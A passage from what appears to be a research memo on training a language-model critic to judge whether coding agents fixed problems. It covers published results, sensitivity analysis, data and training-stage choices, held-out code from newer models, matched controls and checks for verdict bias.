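| Hold out newer models' code | Direct evidence in mathematics, inference for code |
| Run a control without critique content | Standard experimental practice, with similar controls in other studies |
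| Check for bias | Direct evidence from other judges, inference for code |

The closest published example is *SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026), which trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to read the record of a coding agent's work and decide whether the agent had fixed the problem. GPT-5.5 compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem and explained the difference, which gave 10,390 examples for fine-tuning. RL then used about 109,000 attempts labeled only with their test results.

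| Stage | Failed attempts caught | Successful attempts passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3% | 85% | 57% |
| After fine-tuning | 62% | 67% | 66% |
| After RL | 64% | 85% | 78% |

About 66% of the test attempts succeeded, so a critic that approved everything would have matched the fine-tuned model's accuracy. With rejection as the signal, sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8 after fine-tuning and 1.4 after RL. Fine-tuning got the model to reject attempts, and RL made it much better at identifying which ones to reject. Hu and Chong did not try RL alone, so it is unclear whether the fine-tuning was necessary.

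The untrained model rejected only 68 of more than 43,000 attempts, but 51 of those 68 had failed. It may have had some ability to recognise failures but a very high threshold for reporting them. To test this before building a dataset, the company should collect pairs of changes that address the same problem, one correct and one faulty. It should try several prompts, including one that requires the model to give the type of defect and the line, and calculate d′ and the criterion for each prompt. It should also have the model solve the same problems, to distinguish its ability to check solutions from its ability to produce them.

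**Eliciting or adding data.** If one prompt gives a much higher d′ than the others, the model probably has the ability already, and a small dataset may be enough to make the model use it by default. SEE, for example, used only 160 prompts, although it needed many scored answers to each. If d′ is low with every prompt, the company can put the failing test or a correct fix in the prompt. If the verdicts become accurate, the model lacks knowledge about the code, and it needs more training on programming or permission to run tests. If they stay poor, it needs examples of checking. This rule is an inference from the earlier finding that judges improve greatly when they have the correct answer, and nobody has tested it for choosing data.

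**Choosing the stage.** For most companies, fine-tuning followed by RL is the sensible default, because every pipeline described here that combined them improved verdicts in at least one format. A company that trains its own base model could also add code reviews and bug fixes to mid-training. The retry-data and OpenWebMath results make this promising, but those experiments measured problem-solving rather than judging. Forum votes would probably help more with ranking review comments by usefulness than with deciding whether code works, given what Askell and colleagues found about yes-or-no questions.

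The model that writes the training critiques should see the test results and the correct fix, since such information made critiques more useful for training agents, but the critic being trained should see neither. The company should use a fixed list of criteria, include as many correct changes as faulty ones, and keep only critiques whose verdicts match the tests. Checking verdicts will not remove explanations that the model could have invented after seeing the results. A stricter filter would give the critique to another model, let it edit only the lines the critique names, and rerun the tests. The restriction makes it harder for that model to ignore the critique and rewrite the program. RL can use the same repair test as a second reward, as long as it still rewards correct verdicts.

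**Holding out code from newer models.** Hu and Chong tested their critic on problems it had not seen, but Qwen3-Coder-480B had produced all the attempts, so their results do not show how the critic would handle code from a newer model. The company should reserve code from models released after it collected its training data, and compare the critic with the untrained model on code from both older and newer models. The work on judges' shelf life suggests that an older critic will still help but will fall behind one trained on newer answers. All problems from the same software project should also go in either the training set or the test set, because a critic could otherwise benefit from having learned how that project works.

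**Running a matched control.** The company should train three copies of the model on the same code changes and verdicts, with texts of the same length. One copy gets the real critiques, one gets neutral descriptions of what each change does, and one gets critiques of unrelated changes. If the copy with neutral descriptions does as well as the one with real critiques, the benefit came from the verdicts or from training on more code. None of the pipelines described here ran this control. *EnGRICH* came closest by varying the number of human critiques while keeping the labels fixed. The company should repeat the training several times for each copy and include d′ in the comparison, measured on problems that all three solve equally often.

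**Checking for bias.** The company can make pairs of code changes that do the same thing but differ in one feature, such as the length of the comments or a confident claim that all tests pass. The critic should give both the same verdict. If it doesn't, training on counterexamples can help. These should include both good and bad code with the feature, because one-sided counterexamples made some reward models overcorrect. The company should also compare how often the critic raises false alarms on code from different model families. In other studies, judges were more lenient towards models that had learned from the judges' answers, so a critic trained on GPT-5.5's explanations might be more lenient towards code from GPT models.
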